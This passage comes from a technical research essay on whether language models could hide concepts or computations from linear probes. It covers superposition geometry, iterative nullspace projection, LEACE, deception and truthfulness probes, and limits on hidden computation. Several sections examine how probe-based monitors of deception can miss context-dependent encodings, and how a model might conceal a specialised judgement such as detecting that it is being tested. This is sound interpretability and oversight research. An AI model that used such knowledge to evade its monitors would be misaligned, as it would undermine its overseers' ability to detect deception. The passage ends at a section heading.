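where aᵢ is the feature direction, bᵢ is its probe and λ is a positive number. The response of a probe to its own feature is ⟨bᵢ, aᵢ⟩ ≈ ⟨cᵢ, cᵢ⟩ = 1, because the other products are close to zero. Its response to any other feature is also close to zero. Every feature is therefore readable.

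With λ = 3, aᵢ and bᵢ each have a length of about √10, and the cosine of the angle between them is about 1/10, so the probe is about 84 degrees from its feature. Any two feature directions share the large component 3p, so the cosine of the angle between them is about 9/10 and they are only about 26 degrees apart. If p and q are exactly perpendicular to each other and to all the c vectors, this arrangement uses only two extra dimensions.

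The angle between a probe and its own feature is therefore a poor guide to whether the probe works, and so is the angle between two features. In the example, a probe pointing along aᵢ would respond with 10 to its own feature and 9 to every other active one, so it would be useless. Researchers often estimate a concept's direction by subtracting the average activation without the concept from the average with it. If nothing else varies with the label, this gives aᵢ, so a probe built this way would fail even though a fitted one could succeed.

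A well-fitted probe can still read its feature in this arrangement. Its response to the feature is 1, because the vectors are long enough to make up for the small cosine between them. Garg and colleagues also proved that short vectors rule out such small cosines. If no feature or probe vector is longer than 1 and the allowed error is 0.1, each probe must lie within about 26 degrees of its feature.

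### Concepts that no single neuron reads

The argument that what a network uses must be readable assumes that some neuron responds to the concept, but a network can use a concept without such a neuron. Garg and colleagues note that a layer with d₂ neurons amounts to only d₂ linear probes, while its input activation could store exponentially many features. They take this as a sign that layers do more than extract features one at a time.

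Shi and colleagues describe a small trained network in which this happens. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim trained 50 hidden neurons to apply a ReLU separately to each of 100 sparse features, with a loss that penalized large errors heavily. Each feature used 5 to 7 neurons and each neuron served 10 to 12 features, so no neuron stood for one feature. When the researchers moved one feature's pattern of activity to another feature's neurons, the strongest output moved to the second feature in every pair they tested, which showed that the network used this shared code. The code was still readable, because the network's own output weights recovered the features, somewhat reduced in size, as weighted sums of neuron activity.

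A harder case for a probe arises when the neurons jointly compute something that is not linearly readable at their input. Suppose that an activation contains two values, x and y, each +1 or −1, as in Lee and Kondor's test, and the model's behaviour depends on whether they differ. The sum

ReLU(x − y) + ReLU(y − x)

is 2 when they differ and 0 when they match. Neither neuron detects the difference alone, because each is silent in one of the two cases where the values differ. Nor can a linear probe, as Lee and Kondor found, because its score, αx + βy + c, averages c over the matching cases and c over the differing ones, so no threshold can separate them.

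Once the neurons have fired, a linear probe on their outputs can read the difference perfectly. If the neurons write their outputs into the activation along the same direction, a probe on the next layer can read it perfectly too. The argument's guarantee is therefore limited, because a computed concept may be unreadable in the layer that holds its inputs and become readable where the network combines the results. Researchers who probe too early a layer can miss the concept even though no feature directions overlap.

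The two-value example also shows an exception to the claim about single neurons. In Llama 2 and many later language models, each hidden unit multiplies two weighted sums, after passing one of them through an activation function that keeps its sign. If one sum is x and the other is y, the unit's output is positive exactly when the values match. A single unit can therefore respond to a match that no linear probe at its input can detect, although a quadratic probe could.

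Attention heads multiply activations too. To decide how much one token should draw on another, a head computes the score

(Qh₁)·(Kh₂) = (KᵀQh₁)·h₂,

where h₁ and h₂ are the two tokens' activations and Q and K are weight matrices. For a fixed first token, the score is a weighted sum of the values in h₂, just like a linear probe's. But the weights, KᵀQh₁, depend on the first token, so the head effectively applies a different probe to h₂ in each context. It can also detect whether values stored at two different tokens match, which a linear probe reading both activations cannot.

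This freedom is limited because, whatever the first token is, the score can depend on only as many dimensions of h₂ as K has rows. In the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, that is 128 of 4,096. Researchers can therefore capture everything in h₂ that can affect the score by recording Kh₂. Once the attention weights are fixed, the head's output is a linear function of the tokens' activations. So attention is an exception to the argument, but it is easier to monitor than an arbitrary nonlinear reader.

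### One format for many readers

A concept such as the country under discussion can be relevant to a capital city, a currency, a language and much else. If a network writes the concept in r formats and n later components need it, each component may have to read every format, which takes nr sets of connections. Converting the formats into one shared direction takes r sets and reading that direction takes n, for a total of n + r. With 5 formats and 1,000 components, that is 1,005 sets instead of 5,000. Each component also avoids the extra interference from reading several directions.

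The best evidence for such a shared format comes from Gurnee and colleagues (2026), a group that includes researchers at Anthropic, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Working mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5, they measured how a small change to the activation at one layer affects the final layer, at the same token and all later ones. They averaged this effect over a thousand prompts and combined it with the weights that turn final activations into token scores. This gave one direction for each token in the vocabulary. Moving an activation along that direction tends to make the model more likely to produce the token, now or later. In the middle layers, activations typically contained about 25 of these directions at a time.

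Gurnee and colleagues tested whether different parts of a model read the same direction by replacing the component along "France" with an equal component along "China". In prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, the model gave the answer for China each time. In a larger test with 16 such functions of countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap produced the expected answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled its strength. Failures were most common when the original concept was only weakly present along its direction.

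The researchers also compared these word directions with ordinary fitted ones. For 90 questions that required an unstated intermediate fact, they fitted a direction for that fact by subtracting average activations. Only about 10 to 15% of its variance lay along the word directions. Swapping that part changed the answer as expected in 61% of trials. Swapping the much larger remainder did so in 28%, and in 6% when the researchers held the word directions at their original values. The part that the model used for these questions was therefore linearly readable, but a probe may score well on the larger remainder without tracking the part that affects the answer.

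The network's weights also suggest that many components share these directions. In the middle layers, the next layer's neurons amplified the word directions up to about ten times as much as random directions. With the 1% of attention heads that relayed the word directions most faithfully switched off, the model reported a concept injected into its activations 9% of the time, down from 54%. Switching off random heads did not reduce the rate.

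However, other results from Gurnee and colleagues count against the idea that a model stores each concept in a single format. When they replaced "Spanish" with "French" inside a model reading a Spanish passage, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as an author who wrote in the passage's language, yet it continued the passage in fluent Spanish. In another test, where the model had to break lines of text at the right length, they replaced character counts in the forties with counts in the sixties. This changed the length the model gave when asked, from 46 to 65 in one case, but not where it broke the line. The model evidently had the same information in another form, which it used for the more routine task.

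Gurnee and colleagues also cite Bogdan and Lindsey, who found that a model can represent the same fact about someone in different formats, depending on whether the text is currently discussing that person. Only one format was available when the model had to answer an explicit question about the fact.

Much of what a model does seems not to use the shared format. The word directions accounted for at most 10% of the variance in activations beyond what random directions would explain. Removing the ten strongest at each token over a broad range of layers reduced accuracy to nearly zero on questions with an unstated intermediate fact, but barely affected sentiment classification or multiple-choice questions. Gurnee and colleagues caution that a harmful behaviour might not appear in these directions if training had made it sufficiently automatic.

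The other formats may still be readable. For example, a probe fitted specifically to the representation that controls line breaks might work well. The method can't be used to test this because it finds only linear directions tied to single vocabulary tokens. It also doesn't give a monitor a small region to watch, because in the middle layers these directions together span most of the activation's dimensions. Gurnee and colleagues studied large production models and do not know how the shared format changes with model size, so we can't tell from their results whether extra width makes alternative formats more common.

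### Finding the right probe

The argument from neurons shows that a suitable probe exists, but not how to find it. Researchers could copy the weights of a neuron that responds to the concept if they could identify that neuron among hundreds of thousands. Otherwise, they need labelled examples. Shi and colleagues note that a supervised probe tests for a property someone has named in advance, while the features of a trained network are usually unknown. For a concept such as an intention the model conceals, researchers may not know which examples to label as positive.

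The examples used to fit a probe also have to cover the right contexts. If a neuron reads a context-dependent encoding, its weights would work as a probe in every context. But if researchers fit a probe to examples from only some of those contexts, it may fail in the rest.

The argument also doesn't limit a concept to a few directions. The estimate of about 20 directions at width 4,096 applied to a single neuron that had to respond in every context. If a different neuron reads each direction, each neuron has the interference of an ordinary probe, √(k/d), however many directions there are. The network then has to duplicate whatever the neurons do with the concept, and the reuse argument implies that this takes a lot of resources when many functions depend on it. Duplication takes far fewer resources for a concept that affects only one or two behaviours.

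## Whether one concept really occupies many directions

A probe can miss a concept that occupies many directions if the network uses different directions in different contexts and the probe was fitted on only some of those contexts. If the network uses the directions jointly, they amount to a single feature direction, which an ordinary probe can read.

### An example with eight directions

Suppose a network can write a concept along eight perpendicular unit directions, u₁ to u₈. The reading along each direction has independent noise with standard deviation s, which represents interference from other features.

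If the network writes the concept at strength 1 along all eight directions, a probe can average the eight readings. The signal in the average is still 1, but the noise falls to s/√8, or about 0.35s. Extra copies therefore make the concept easier to read, and even a probe that reads only one of the eight directions would work, with noise s. The improvement comes from writing a longer vector, which also interferes more with other features. If the network kept the vector's length at 1, each copy would have strength 1/√8, and the best probe would have noise s, the same as for a single direction.

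Now suppose the network uses one direction in each of eight contexts, and researchers fit a probe on examples from the first four. The probe's weights are u₁ + u₂ + u₃ + u₄, so it scores 1 for the concept in those contexts and 0 in the other four, and its noise is 2s. A probe that scores 1 in all eight contexts has noise √8·s, or about 2.8s. No such linear probe can have less noise, because it needs a weight of 1 along each of the eight perpendicular directions.

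The table shows what happens if s = 0.1 and the probe reports the concept whenever its score exceeds 0.5.

| Encoding | Probe | Score when the concept is present | Noise | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | Average of all eight directions | 1 | 0.035 | Practically none |
| Context-dependent | Fitted on four contexts | 1 in those four, 0 in the others | 0.20 | 0.6% |
| Context-dependent | Fitted on all eight contexts | 1 | 0.28 | 3.9% |

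The probe fitted on four contexts would have an AUROC of about 0.75 on a test set drawn equally from all eight. If researchers tested it only on the four it was fitted on, its AUROC would be almost 1, and they would have no warning of the failure.

The extra noise in the last row is specific to linear probes. A monitor with eight neurons, one for each direction, could apply the threshold to each reading separately and report the concept if any neuron responded, with a false alarm rate of about 2 in a million. The network's own neurons could do the same.

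A real encoding might also include a direction shared by all contexts. Suppose the network writes g + uⱼ in context j, where g is a unit direction perpendicular to every uⱼ. A probe fitted on the first context would have weights (g + u₁)/2 and score 1 there but only 0.5 elsewhere. Researchers could instead take examples from all eight contexts and subtract the average activation without the concept from the average with it. This would give g + (u₁ + … + u₈)/8, which is mostly g. Rescaled, this probe scores 1 in every context, with noise of only 0.94s. Probes fitted on one context can therefore transfer poorly to others even when a single good probe exists for all of them.

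### Counting directions by erasing them

Researchers often estimate how many directions a concept occupies with iterative nullspace projection, which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, developed to remove information such as gender from representations. The procedure for a yes-or-no concept is:

1. Fit a linear probe for the concept, with weights w.
2. Remove the part of every activation h that lies along w, by replacing h with h − (w·h)w/‖w‖². The probe now gives every input the same score.
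3. Fit a new probe on what remains, and remove its direction too.
4. Stop when a new probe does no better than always guessing the more common label.

The number of rounds is the count of directions. Ravfogel and colleagues applied the method to word embeddings, fixed vectors for words. At first, a linear classifier perfectly separated 7,500 male-associated words from 7,500 female-associated ones. After 35 rounds its accuracy was 49.3%, although a small nonlinear network still reached 85.0%. They described the gender subspace as spanned by "dozens to hundreds of orthogonal directions".

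Such a count may not be the number of places where a network stores a concept, and reading it that way would make redundancy look very common. The interpretation also matters for monitoring, because *Caught in the Act* (2025) applied the procedure to deceptive arguments written by six language models.

But we can't use the count to tell the two encodings apart in the eight-direction example, because it is 1 for both. With the joint encoding, the first probe points along the sum of the eight directions, and removing that direction erases the concept completely.

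With the context-dependent encoding, and equal numbers of examples from each context, the first probe again points along the sum. Removing that direction turns uⱼ into uⱼ − (u₁ + … + u₈)/8. These remainders add up to zero over the eight contexts, so the average activation is now the same with and without the concept. A second probe fitted on all the examples therefore has no average difference to detect, and the count is again 1. But each remainder has a length of 0.94, so a probe fitted in a single context would detect the concept almost as well as before.

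Ravfogel and colleagues noted this risk. A method could remove gender across a dataset of people from many professions but leave it recoverable by a probe among nurses. They therefore changed the procedure to fit each round's probe on people from one randomly chosen profession.

### A count of two where one direction is enough

The count can also be too high. Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension*, proved this with an activation of two values,

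(S + aN, N),

where S and N are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1, and a is a constant. The label is the sign of S, and N is noise. One direction is enough to read the label, because the weights (1, −a) give S + aN − aN = S.

If a = 0, the first probe reads the first value. Removing its direction leaves only N, which has nothing to do with the label, so the count is 1. For any other a, the first fitted probe points along (1, −a), and removing it leaves the perpendicular direction (a, 1). The reading along that direction is proportional to

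a(S + aN) + N = aS + (1 + a²)N.

This still contains S, so a second probe does better than chance. Removing the second direction leaves nothing, so the count is 2.

With a = 1, the leftover reading is S + 2N, which gives an AUROC of about 0.70 when used as a score. The second probe therefore seems to have found another, weaker copy of the concept, although S appears only in the first value. This happens because the first probe used the second value to cancel noise. Its weights point along (1, −a), but S enters the activation along (1, 0), so removing the probe's direction removes only part of S. The effect would be extreme in the earlier example, where the probe is almost perpendicular to its feature.

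The gender experiment has a similar structure. Ravfogel and colleagues chose the male-associated and female-associated words by their position along one direction, the difference between the vectors for "he" and "she". That direction alone is enough to separate the two groups, even though the procedure ran for 35 rounds. The later probes found real correlations, since word vectors contain much that varies with gender, but they are not evidence of 35 separate copies of the concept.

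Jin and colleagues also tested whether the problem appears with a finite number of examples. They followed the procedure of Joseph and colleagues, who had found tens of directions in video models and concluded that those models represent physical variables in a distributed way. The target was a position on a circle instead of the sign of S. Such a position needs two dimensions, so each round removed two directions from an activation of four values.

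They ran each setting 20 times with 4,000 examples. Erasure stopped after one round in every run with a = 0 or a = 0.25. At the five larger values, from 0.5 to 2, every run lasted at least two rounds. With a = 1, the average was 5.75 rounds, even with a cap of eight. At two directions per round, that makes more than eleven directions in a four-dimensional space, which is possible only because later rounds partly repeat earlier ones.

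Too few examples can inflate the count of directions even without correlated noise. In another test by Jin and colleagues, the label depended on just one of 1,024 independent values. When they estimated the direction from 100 examples and removed it, a new probe still had an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.57 when they used 8,000 examples. An inaccurate estimate removes only part of the concept, and the next probe finds the rest.

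These results remove one argument for redundancy, because we would expect a high count even from a single direction if the noise were correlated or there were too few examples. They do not show that language models store each concept only once.

### Erasing a concept in one step

LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) avoids the repeated rounds. *LEACE* (2023) proves that no linear probe can do better than a constant guess if and only if the average activation is the same for every label. The "if" half holds because a linear probe's average score for a label equals its score for that label's average activation. If the average activations are equal, every label gets the same average score. Under the usual convex measures of error, replacing the varying scores with their average cannot increase the error, so a constant guess does at least as well as the probe.

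Erasing a yes-or-no concept only requires removing a single direction, the difference between the average activations with and without the concept. LEACE rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, removes this difference, and then reverses the rescaling. This is the smallest change that erases the concept, measured by average squared distance.

In the example from Jin and colleagues, LEACE turns (S + aN, N) into (aN, N), which no longer contains S. LEACE uses the probe's weights, (1, −a), to determine how much to subtract, and the difference between averages, (1, 0), to determine the direction. Iterative nullspace projection uses the probe's weights for both.

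The number of dimensions removed to erase a concept depends heavily on the method. *LEACE* describes an experiment on erasing each word's part of speech, one of 18 categories, from BERT, an early language model. The LEACE method removed 17 dimensions. Twenty rounds of iterative nullspace projection removed 360, and a probe could still do better than guessing the most common category. For gender in word embeddings, *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that removing one direction, the difference between the two gender groups' averages, worked about as well as 35 rounds of iterative nullspace projection.

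Removing too many dimensions can also mislead researchers about where a model uses a concept. Erasing part-of-speech information from BERT damaged word prediction most at layer 6 with iterative nullspace projection, but at layer 11 with LEACE. The LEACE result is more credible, because iterative nullspace projection removed hundreds of dimensions, and the resulting damage may have little to do with parts of speech.

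The same paper erased part-of-speech information at every layer of larger models and measured how well they predicted text. For the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA, the error rose from 0.62 to 1.96 bits per byte. Removing the same number of random directions left it at 0.62. The model therefore seems to depend on information that lies in a few dimensions of each layer, and it had no backup good enough to make up for the loss. But part of speech has many uses, so by the reuse argument a model is less likely to duplicate it than a concept that affects only one or two behaviours.

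LEACE has the same weakness as the count when a concept depends on context. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied this weakness in image models, where an attribute can remain linearly readable within groups after LEACE has erased it from the data as a whole. In one test on chest X-rays, the authorised task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the attribute to hide was whether the patient had a chest tube, which is much more common among patients with that diagnosis. After LEACE, probes could still detect chest tubes among patients with the same diagnosis.

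He and colleagues proved that this is unavoidable if the attribute and the task are associated and the task remains linearly readable. To see why, suppose that the average activation depended only on the diagnosis, with value m₁ for patients who have a collapsed lung and m₀ for those who don't. Let π₁ be the share of patients with a collapsed lung among those with a tube, and π₀ the share among those without. The averages for patients with and without a tube would then differ by

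(π₁ − π₀)(m₁ − m₀).

The two shares differ, so this is zero only if m₁ = m₀, and then no linear probe could read the diagnosis either.

Being able to read a concept within groups therefore doesn't prove that its encoding depends on context. The model might encode "chest tube" along the same direction for everyone, and the leftover signal might come from the tube's association with the diagnosis. Researchers looking for separate encodings need equal proportions of positive and negative examples in each context.

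### Evidence from language models

*Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) compared a single direction with a full 1,024-dimensional probe at separating 200 reasoning problems from 200 factual questions in Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model. The single direction was the difference between the two groups' average activations. Both methods had an AUROC of 1.00.

This is weak evidence that the model represents reasoning along a single direction. A linear probe with 1,024 weights is itself one direction, so the comparison shows only that a simple estimate of the direction worked as well as a fitted one. The two groups also differed enough in vocabulary that a classifier based on word frequencies alone separated them with an AUROC of 0.99.

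A similar confusion affects evidence on the other side. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) instructed Google's Gemma 3 models to answer questions either honestly or falsely, and fitted probes to tell the two apart. Probes using only the first principal component, the direction along which activations vary most, had an AUROC between 0.61 and 0.80 depending on the model. Probes using five components had an AUROC between 0.91 and 0.99, and Kumar takes this to reject the single-direction hypothesis. But a linear probe on five components combines them into one weighted sum, which is one direction in the original space. The result shows that the direction that best separates the answers differs from the direction of greatest variation.

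Kumar also tested whether the differences between honest and deceptive activations concentrate in a few directions, by comparing them with the same differences after randomly reversing some of them. No direction passed the test. But reversing a vector doesn't change how far it extends along any line, so the test would probably have found nothing even if all the differences had been identical.

Kumar's experiment with writing styles is more informative, and it closely resembles the eight-direction example. Kumar had the models answer in eight styles, including those of a pirate, a robot and a sarcastic speaker. On the largest model, a probe fitted on plain text dropped to an average AUROC of 0.485 across the styles. Kumar then added examples in four of the styles, fitted a new probe and tested it on the other four. The new probe's AUROC was 0.983, but it would have been about 0.5 if the model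 had used a perpendicular direction for each style.

Whatever this probe detected, the model did not encode it separately for each style. The styled examples account for only part of the recovery, because Kumar also moved the probe to a different layer, where a probe fitted on plain text already averaged 0.921 on the four held-out styles. The probe may have detected the instruction to lie rather than deception, because it gave almost the same results when the model had been told to lie but answered correctly anyway.

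Probes transferred much worse between Kumar's three kinds of deception: false answers to factual questions, deceptive role-play, and statements that contradict the model's own beliefs. On the largest model, a probe for false factual answers had an AUROC of 0.46 on role-play, which is close to what perpendicular directions would give. Its AUROC on the dataset of contradicted beliefs was 0.147, far below chance, so the probe must have detected something that also varied with the label in that dataset, but in the opposite direction.

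One possible explanation is that a feature changes sign between contexts. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) found a few sparse features that change sign when a model is told to deceive, but it did not test whether they affect the output. Another is that the probe learned an incidental property that correlated with deception in one dataset and with honesty in the other. Under either explanation, the low score would not mean that the model had moved the concept to an unused direction.

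### Shared and separate directions for truth

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed evidence in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They found both shared and separate directions. They used true and false statements of five kinds: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts within fiction and ethical claims. They also collected sycophantic lies, in which a model abandons its earlier answer to agree with the user.

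In Llama-3.3-70B, probes fitted on any one of the five kinds of statement worked well on the others, but their AUROC on sycophantic lies was only around 0.55. A single probe fitted on all the datasets did about as well on each one as that dataset's own probe. In the example with a shared part g, individual probes likewise transfer badly and a joint probe works everywhere. The AUROC for transfer between factual statements and sycophantic lies was 0.74 in the base model and 0.62 after chat training, so ordinary training may have made the encodings more separate.

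Ying and colleagues then used LEACE to erase one kind of truth at a time and fitted new probes on the others. The new probes still classified their own kind of statement perfectly, but they no longer transferred to some of the other kinds. If false statements differed from true ones along the same direction for every kind, erasing the difference for one kind would have erased it for all of them. The kinds must therefore have partly distinct directions. These directions may not all represent truth, because a language model wrote most of the statements and may have made its false ones sound different for each kind.

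They also searched for directions with a version of iterative nullspace projection. They first removed five directions that predicted truth in every domain, then others that did so in only some domains. After that, they still found directions that predicted truth well in one domain and at close to chance in the rest. The objection from Jin and colleagues applies to the five general directions, some of which may be leftovers of a single direction. It could also apply to the domain-specific ones, because noise that is correlated differently in each domain would give each domain its own leftovers.

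A wide angle between two probes is poor evidence that they detect different things. Ying and colleagues used a probe's similarity to the target domain's own probe to predict how well it would transfer to that domain. Ordinary cosine similarity explained 56% of the variation in transfer, while a cosine weighted toward directions along which the activations vary more explained 98%. The weighted cosine is essentially the correlation between the two probes' scores. The activations had 8,192 dimensions but varied mainly along fewer than 100, so two probes could differ greatly along the remaining dimensions and still give almost the same scores.

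Ying and colleagues tested whether the directions affect a model's behavior by adding them to the activations of a smaller Llama model as it answered 1,024 factual questions. Most of the domain-specific directions made the correct answer slightly more likely relative to a wrong one, with an average change of 0.05 in the log-probability difference. The general direction reduced the difference by 0.07. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a mixture of specific ones, useful for monitoring although the model itself does not use it. However, the effects are small, and adding a direction shows only that it can influence the output. Testing whether the model normally relies on that direction requires removing it.

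### Concepts that need more than one dimension

Some concepts occupy several directions because one is not enough to represent them. Suppose a model places the days of the week evenly around a circle, so that day k has the coordinates

(cos 2πk/7, sin 2πk/7),

with Monday as day 0. Along the first coordinate, Monday has the value 1, Tuesday and Sunday both have 0.62, Wednesday and Saturday have −0.22, and Thursday and Friday have −0.90. A probe with a threshold of 0.8 can pick out Monday, but nothing that reads only this coordinate can distinguish Tuesday from Sunday. Counting forward by some number of days is a rotation of the circle, which needs both coordinates.

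An accurate count for this concept would be two directions, with no redundancy. Removing the first coordinate of the circle leaves Monday at 0, in the middle of the other days, so a linear probe can no longer isolate it. A threshold can still separate only Wednesday and Saturday, at the two ends, from the rest. If the two directions held copies of the same information, all seven days would remain readable after the loss of one.

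A single name can also cover several concepts. "Deception" might include representing a statement as false, intending to mislead, and following an instruction to play a dishonest character. These can occur separately, so it would be useful for a model to represent them along different directions. In one clear example, Ying and colleagues told the model to pretend to be dishonest and then counted true statements as lies, because the user expected false ones. A probe fitted on these labels had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary true and false statements, which is unsurprising because the labels were reversed.

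A probe for one kind of deception can miss another, so a monitor may fail in the same way whether "deception" covers several concepts or is one concept with many directions. But finding several concepts under one name is not evidence that the model is using spare width to represent one concept in several ways, and fitting a probe for each concept is a simpler remedy.

### Testing transfer and removal together

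Researchers could test whether a model uses a context-dependent encoding by checking whether a probe transfers between contexts and combining this with ablation, which means removing directions from the model as it runs. They would choose one behaviour that occurs in eight contexts, such as giving an answer that the model represents as false, and balance the labels in each context. They would fit a probe on four contexts and test it on the other four. Then they would find the concept's direction separately in each of the first four contexts, remove all of these directions and measure the behaviour in all eight.

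| How the model writes the concept | Probe in the four held-out contexts | Behaviour after the removal |
|---|---|---|
| Along one direction, or jointly along several | Works | Changes in all eight contexts |
| Along a separate direction in each context | Fails | Changes in the first four, continues in the others |
| Partly shared and partly separate | Works less well | Changes in the first four, and partly in the others |

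In the example with a shared part g, the probe would score 0.8 in the held-out contexts if it scored 1 in the others. Removing the four directions would leave 60% of the squared length of the concept's vector in the held-out contexts.

Ying and colleagues come closest to this test. They measured transfer and erased directions, but then checked what probes could read, not what the model did. Gurnee and colleagues come closer on behaviour, because their word swaps changed some of the model's uses of a concept and left others intact.

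If a behaviour continues after researchers remove a direction, they may have removed the wrong one, so the model doesn't necessarily have a second copy of the concept. Suppose that deceptive answers in the training examples are also more formal, and that the difference between averages is a + 3c, where a is the unit direction for deception and c is a perpendicular unit direction for formality. A probe along this difference could separate the examples very well. But removing that direction turns a into 0.9a − 0.3c, which is 95% as long. The behaviour would continue because the model had lost most of its information about formality and almost none about deception. The true/false probe for Gemma described earlier had a similar problem, since removing features that mattered only to the probe changed few of the model's answers.

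Later layers might also rebuild a concept from information that the removal left in place, such as the activations of earlier tokens. Fitting new probes after the removal, at the same layer and at later ones, would show whether this had happened. Researchers would also need to remove an equal number of random directions for comparison, as *LEACE* did.

The clearest evidence for hiding would be three results in the held-out contexts: the original probe fails, the behaviour continues after that probe's direction is removed, and a new probe fitted in those contexts yields a direction whose removal stops the behaviour.

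## How much can be computed, and not only stored, in the spare room

To hide a computation from a probe, a model needs a free direction to store the hidden value, weights that compute that value from other features, and later weights that turn it into behaviour. The number of weights grows much more slowly with width than the number of nearly perpendicular directions, and this limits how much a wider model can compute.

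### A limit from counting

*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) compares storing features with computing them. Storing m′ features can take only about log m′ neurons if few are active at once. For computation, the paper considers the AND of two features, which is 1 if both are present and 0 otherwise. An architecture whose weights can be set to compute any list of m′ such ANDs needs at least on the order of m′ log m′ parameters and √(m′ log m′) neurons.

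The proof counts functions. The ANDs of m′ pairs of features can be assigned to a network's m′ outputs in m′! orders, and each order gives a different function. The architecture is the same for all of them, so each function needs its own setting of the weights. B bits allow only 2^B settings, so the weights must contain at least log₂(m′!) bits, which is roughly m′ log₂ m′ when m′ is large. A network with a fixed number of d × d weight matrices and a fixed number of bits per weight contains order d² bits, so d must be at least of order √(m′ log m′).

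For a million ANDs, log₂(m′!) is about 18.5 million bits. At 16 bits per weight, that is 1.16 million weights, or one square matrix about 1,075 wide.

A network of width d can therefore compute at most on the order of d²/log d such features. Ignoring constants, doubling the width from 4,096 to 8,192 multiplies this limit by 4 × 12/13, or about 3.7. For a single matrix of 16-bit weights, the limit rises from about 12 million ANDs to 45 million. The same doubling squares the guaranteed number of nearly perpendicular directions, from 28,000 to 780 million.

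The argument assumes nothing about activation functions or connections, so a cleverer design cannot avoid the limit. It also works if the network may be wrong on a fraction ε of inputs, with ε below one half. In that case, Adler and Shavit count only functions that differ from each other on more than 2ε of the inputs. A network that is wrong on a fraction ε is then still closer to its intended function than to any other in the count, so its weights still identify that function. Enough functions remain for the bound to keep the same form.

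Much of the bound comes from counting the order of the outputs. If the order doesn't matter, the weights only need to specify which pairs the network computes. With 10,000 input features there are about 50 million pairs, and by Adler and Shavit's formula, choosing a million of them takes at least 5.6 million bits instead of 18.5 million. If the network must compute every pair, only one set of pairs is possible, so the counting argument gives no limit. However, a later neuron that uses a particular AND still needs the right weights to select it, so ignoring the order may only move those bits to the next layer.

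### One small computation can still be cheap

The bound applies to an architecture that must be able to compute a whole family of functions. As Adler and Shavit point out, it does not show that any particular function needs many parameters. A single neuron can compute one AND as

ReLU(x + y − 1),

where x and y are the two feature values, each 0 or 1.

By the same count, a hidden computation made of a thousand ANDs takes at least 8,500 bits to specify, or about 0.003% of the bits in one 16-bit matrix of width 4,096. At width 8,192 the share falls to 0.0008%, because a computation of fixed size takes up less of a wider model. The count is only a minimum, but even the simplest design, with one neuron per AND, needs just a thousand neurons.

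The bound gives good reason to doubt that room for hidden computation grows exponentially with a model's width. But it does little to rule out that a model might conceal one specialised judgement, such as whether someone is testing it. A large body of hidden reasoning would be harder to fit, because it would need weights that are also needed for everything else the model has learned.

A trained language model also computes only one function, so applying the bound to language models takes a further step. Adler and Shavit sketch an argument that if training on each reordering of a text of r words produced a substantially different function, the architecture would need on the order of r log r bits of parameters. They do not prove that different reorderings would produce substantially different functions.

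### Sharing neurons between computations

If each computation in a model has its own neurons, researchers can look for those neurons one by one. When computations share neurons, the model can compute more and this search becomes harder. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) shows how a layer can compute far more ANDs than it has neurons.

Computing the AND of every pair of 1,000 input features would take 499,500 neurons at one neuron per pair. Hänni and colleagues instead connect each neuron to a random subset of the features, with weight 1, and subtract 1 from the total, so the neuron responds only if at least two features in its subset are present. They read the AND of two particular features from the average output of all the neurons connected to both.

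Suppose the layer has 10,000 neurons and each is connected to each feature with probability 0.05. Any two features then share about 25 neurons. If both features are present, all 25 respond and their average output is at least 1. If only one is present, along with an unrelated feature, only the shared neurons that are also connected to the unrelated feature respond. These are about one in twenty, so the average is typically about 0.05. With four unrelated features it is about 0.2, which is still easy to tell from 1. The method fails when many features are present at once, because most neurons then respond even without both features of the pair.

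Adler and Shavit use a different arrangement for inputs that take part in few ANDs. They give each AND its own random set of neurons and send both of its inputs to that set. The sets overlap, but each pair of inputs adds up to 2 only on its own set, and later steps remove the weaker responses caused by the overlaps. They use a separate method for inputs that take part in many ANDs. The full network makes no errors and needs order √m′ log m′ neurons, which is close to the minimum.

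Both constructions need very sparse features. Adler and Shavit's basic version allows only two active inputs, and allowing v active inputs multiplies the required width by a factor of order v·2^v·log m for m input features. Without the logarithm, that factor is 10,240 for v = 10. Hänni and colleagues' construction for networks with many layers needs a width of order m^(2/3)s², where s is the number of active features. With a million features and 50 active, this is 25 million, ignoring constants and logarithms. Better constructions may exist, but these two don't show that a language model of ordinary width could compute this way with dozens of features active.

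### Why errors need correcting

Interference causes more trouble in computation than in storage because a neuron's error becomes part of the next layer's input, while a probe's reading error affects only the probe. An error that doubled at every layer would grow from 0.05 to 0.8 in four layers, and the next AND could no longer separate present features from absent ones.

Hänni and colleagues therefore place an error-correction layer after each layer of ANDs. Two neurons are enough to correct a single reading x:

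ReLU(2x − 0.5) − ReLU(2x − 1.5).

This function is 0 when x is 0.25 or below and 1 when x is 0.75 or above, so it turns 0.1 into 0 and 0.9 into 1. The layers have to correct more features than they have neurons, so the features share neurons. Sharing works only if the incoming errors are already small.

This requirement limits how many features the network can handle. According to *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026), which restates their theorem, a correction layer of width d with m features tolerates incoming errors of up to about d^(1/4)/m^(1/2), ignoring logarithms and treating the number of active features as fixed. A layer of ANDs produces errors of about 1/d^(1/2). The correction therefore works if

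1/d^(1/2) ≤ d^(1/4)/m^(1/2), or m ≤ d^(3/2).

Under the d^(3/2) limit, doubling the width allows about 2.8 times as many features, fewer than the 3.7 times that the counting argument permits. That limit is specific to this design, since Adler and Shavit's construction gets closer to d².

### Whether correction removes faint signals

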